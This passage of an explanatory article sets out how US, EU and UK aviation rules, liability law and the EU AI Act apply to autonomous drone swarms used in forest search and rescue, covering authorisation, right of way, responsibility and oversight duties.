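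The most disputed part of the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a drone. The proposal makes exceptions for busy airspace, the most densely populated areas, and aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports. These exceptions might not cover a rescue helicopter with a broken transmitter flying into or out of a forest clearing. The drones should give way to that helicopter even if the final rule doesn't require it.

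The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan also reports that the GAO, Congress's auditor, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions. After the helicopter collision in Kerr County, rescue services have good reason to write their own procedures without waiting for the FAA's.

### Permission in the EU and the UK

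EU law sorts drone flights into three categories. Flights in the "open" category need no authorisation, but the pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers. A swarm searching a forest would usually fall between them, in the "specific" category, and the organisation flying it would need an authorisation from the national aviation authority.

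Applicants usually support their request with a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA:

1. Describe the flight, the drones and the people involved.
2. Estimate the risk to people on the ground, from the drones' size and speed and the number of people below.
3. Estimate the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
4. Combine the two into one of six levels, which determines how much evidence the authority expects.
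5. Provide that evidence, for example about training, equipment and what stops a drone from leaving the area.

The forest has a low ground-risk score because few people are in it. The air risk is harder to judge, since a rescue helicopter may arrive at any time. The assessment covers only harm that the drones could cause, so the service needs separate evidence that they can find people and that the search map is reliable.

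The EU's main aviation law also exempts police, firefighting and search and rescue flights that a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, carries out under a member state's control. National rules apply instead, though a state can choose to use the EU's. Volunteers called out by the police may therefore fly under different rules from a university testing the same swarm in the same forest. An exercise involving both could fall under either set of rules, so the organisers should ask the national authority first.

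The UK kept the three categories when it left the EU, and its regulator, the CAA, introduced a British version of the SORA in April 2025. A swarm flying out of sight normally needs an authorisation there too. The CAA has also issued exemptions that relax some limits for emergency services when life is at risk. Each exemption has its own conditions, and one that lets a drone fly further than usual doesn't automatically let one person fly several drones at once.

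### Who is legally responsible

Under Part 107, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. That is a heavy responsibility for someone supervising twelve drones that choose their own routes. The Part 108 proposal would move much of it to the organisation operating the drones.

EU and UK law already divide responsibility between the "operator", the organisation that runs the flights, and the "remote pilot", the person at the controls. The rescue service would have to provide procedures, training and suitable drones, and the person supervising the swarm would have to follow the procedures and step in when necessary. These duties can overlap. If a drone hits a helicopter because the supervisor was checking a sighting, investigators could ask why the supervisor didn't react and why the service gave one person both jobs.

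Compensation is separate from the flying rules. Someone hurt by a falling drone might claim against the service for carelessness or against the manufacturer for a defect. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from the software's maker without proving carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A family whose relative died because the map was wrong would have a harder case, since they would have to show that a correct map would have saved their relative.

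Legal responsibility, like moral responsibility, can fall on a person who had little chance to prevent a mistake. The rescue service can reduce this risk by writing down, before the first flight, who may change the plan, who must approve it and how many drones one person may supervise.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act may cover some of the swarm's software even when aviation law exempts the flight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services and systems that triage emergency patients. Software that ranks injured people for the ground teams probably falls under that list, while software that only keeps drones apart probably does not. The classification is less clear for software that chooses where to search first, because that choice also affects whom rescuers reach first.

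However, if the AI is part of a drone's own safety equipment, the Act leaves most requirements to aviation law, and the European Commission must take the Act into account when it writes aviation rules.

Recognising faces from the air would raise further legal problems. The Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places. It makes an exception for targeted searches for missing people, but only with prior authorisation and where national law allows it. A detector that only recognises human shapes doesn't identify anyone, so the ban doesn't apply to it.

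The supplier of a high-risk system has to test it, document it and manage its risks. The rescue service has to keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. The duties for uses on the high-risk list were due to begin in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A service buying a swarm should check which date applies to its software and, whatever the date, put the testing and logging duties into the contract.
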